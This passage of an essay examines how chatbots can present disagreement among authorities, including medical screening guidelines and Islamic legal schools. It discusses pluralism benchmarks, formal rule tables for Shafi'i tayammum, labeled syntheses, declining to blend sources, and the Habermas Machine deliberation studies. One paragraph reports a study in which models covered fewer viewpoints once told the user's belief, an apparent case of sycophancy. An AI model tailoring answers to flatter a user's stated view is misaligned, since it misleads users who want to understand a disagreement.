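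*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) asked about 1,200 Americans to write their own opinions on contested questions, then rate how well eight models' answers represented them. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, where the score is the average share of viewpoints that an answer represents. A moderate answer isn't a good substitute for a range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that in this research, viewpoint coverage scores tended to be lower where political neutrality was higher.

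*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that asking whether an entire answer represents someone's view tends to favor answers that take one side. It therefore asks whether the answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's view, which favors answers with several perspectives. A yes to either question doesn't establish that the answer states each position completely. The tool in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's opinions into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. A model could cover every claim and still attach one group's reasons to another group's conclusion.

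To avoid composites, an answer has to keep each source's decisions and conditions together. This can take a lot of space, though grouping sources that agree would shorten the answer. The five American bodies in the mammogram table accept only three main schedules among them, which a chatbot could list in a few lines. For a patient with five diseases and a dozen drugs, listing every guideline's complete advice would take much longer and still wouldn't show how to combine the guidelines. None of these studies measured whether readers could use such an answer to make a choice.

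### Asking the user, and formal models of one school

Asking which source applies works best when the user already follows one. A Maliki can say so, and the chatbot can then answer every linked question from Maliki law. A patient is less likely to know which hypertension guideline her doctor uses, and many people have no reason to prefer one source to another.

The answer also has to reflect the source that the user names. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a label with stereotypes of the group. Asking what the user believes, instead of which source governs the question, adds another risk. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once they knew the user's belief, an apparent case of sycophancy. This is a serious problem for users who want to understand the disagreement.

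Formal models could make answers about a named school more reliable. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim*, represents one topic in one school's reference text as a table of every possible case. The worked example is the Shafi'i rule on *tayammum*, the use of clean dust in place of water before prayer. It has five yes-or-no conditions: whether the person is ritually impure, whether water is available, whether the person has a valid excuse, whether the time for prayer has begun, and whether suitable dust is available. These give 2⁵ = 32 cases, and tayammum is allowed in three of them. A program reduces the table to a short rule:

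impure AND prayer time has begun AND suitable dust AND (no water OR valid excuse)

Abdelwahab proposes building such tables for each school and comparing them to find where the schools differ. A program could also use the tables to check whether any one school accepts all the details of an act, as the whole-answer test requires. But jurists would have to fill in the tables, and the published example covers only this topic in one school.

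The design also raises the old dispute between Ibn Ziyad and al-Haytami. To keep the tables small, Abdelwahab's table for prayer replaces the conditions for purification with a single input, whether the person is ritually pure, and adds intention, direction and covering the body. This needs 16 rows instead of 256. But if the purity input could come from any school's table, the program would accept a Hanafi ablution followed by a Shafi'i prayer, which Ibn Ziyad would allow but al-Haytami wouldn't. To apply al-Haytami's rule, the program would have to record which school's table the purity result came from. Abdelwahab already allows for extra inputs when a later ruling depends on how someone became pure, so this would be a small change.

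*Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (Abdelwahab, 2026) describes a system that would translate Classical Arabic into logical rules and apply them automatically. The system needs text with every vowel marked, and Abdelwahab lists obtaining the legal knowledge as a bottleneck. For now, a chatbot given the user's school would still depend on a language model's imperfect knowledge of the school or on passages from the school's books.

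### Labeling a synthesis or declining

Of the five approaches, only a labeled synthesis preserves a new compromise. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system for organizing research papers, uses a format that would suit this. Each synthesis records its conclusion, its scope, and the facts behind it, each marked as supporting, opposing or limiting the conclusion. For the mammogram schedule, the record would show that the American Cancer Society supports starting at 45 but opposes the two-year interval before 55, and that the Task Force does the reverse. The scope would be women at average risk, and the record would name the two guidelines considered.

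Such a label prevents misattribution, but it doesn't replace a panel's work, which *GUIDE* (2026) describes as building a consensus that experts are accountable for. Guideline updates are typically more than two years apart, so a labeled synthesis may sometimes reflect new evidence before any guideline does. *GUIDE* proposes that language models assist the experts, who would still make the recommendations.

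Declining makes the most sense when the issues are closely linked and every source would reject the combination, but it is hard to get right. On benchmark questions that a system should decline, such as requests for prescriptions, ARCagent scored 81.2% and the best general-purpose model scored 76.1%. These questions concern missing evidence and medical risk, so they don't show whether models can recognize a bad combination.

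If a chatbot refuses to answer at all, the user may combine the sources on their own. It can usually decline to blend them and still give each source's full answer. For ME/CFS, it could refuse to suggest a gentler form of graded exercise and give NICE's and the German institute's positions instead.

### The Habermas Machine

A synthesis has a stronger claim to acceptance if the people it represents can judge it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote several possible group statements. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used a voting rule to select the top statements.

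The participants then ranked real statements themselves, criticized the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. A group statement could be a composite that nobody in the group had proposed, but everyone read it as a whole and could object to how its parts fit together.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in the study of 5,734 participants, more than 56% preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterward, and the researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

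Someone may prefer one statement to another and still disagree with part of it, and a majority can prefer a statement that a minority rejects. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the AI mediation system gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight in its first statements but tended to give minorities too much weight after the critiques. They suggest that designers could adjust the voting rule to reflect different ideas of fairness.

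Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should be organized around reaching consensus. People may also be reluctant to take part in deliberation run with AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join such a deliberation, particularly if they were already skeptical of AI. The participants didn't see the kind of statements that the Habermas Machine writes.

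Deliberation requires participants to keep reading, writing and returning. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to reduce this effort by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which could let many more people take part. But if the representatives also approve the final statement, their approval is only a prediction of what the people would have said.

Combining expert traditions raises the same difficulty. A chatbot can predict how the Task Force and the American Cancer Society would rate a schedule, but it can't obtain their votes during a conversation. These bodies could rate common combinations of their advice in advance and publish which ones they would tolerate, so a chatbot wouldn't have to guess.
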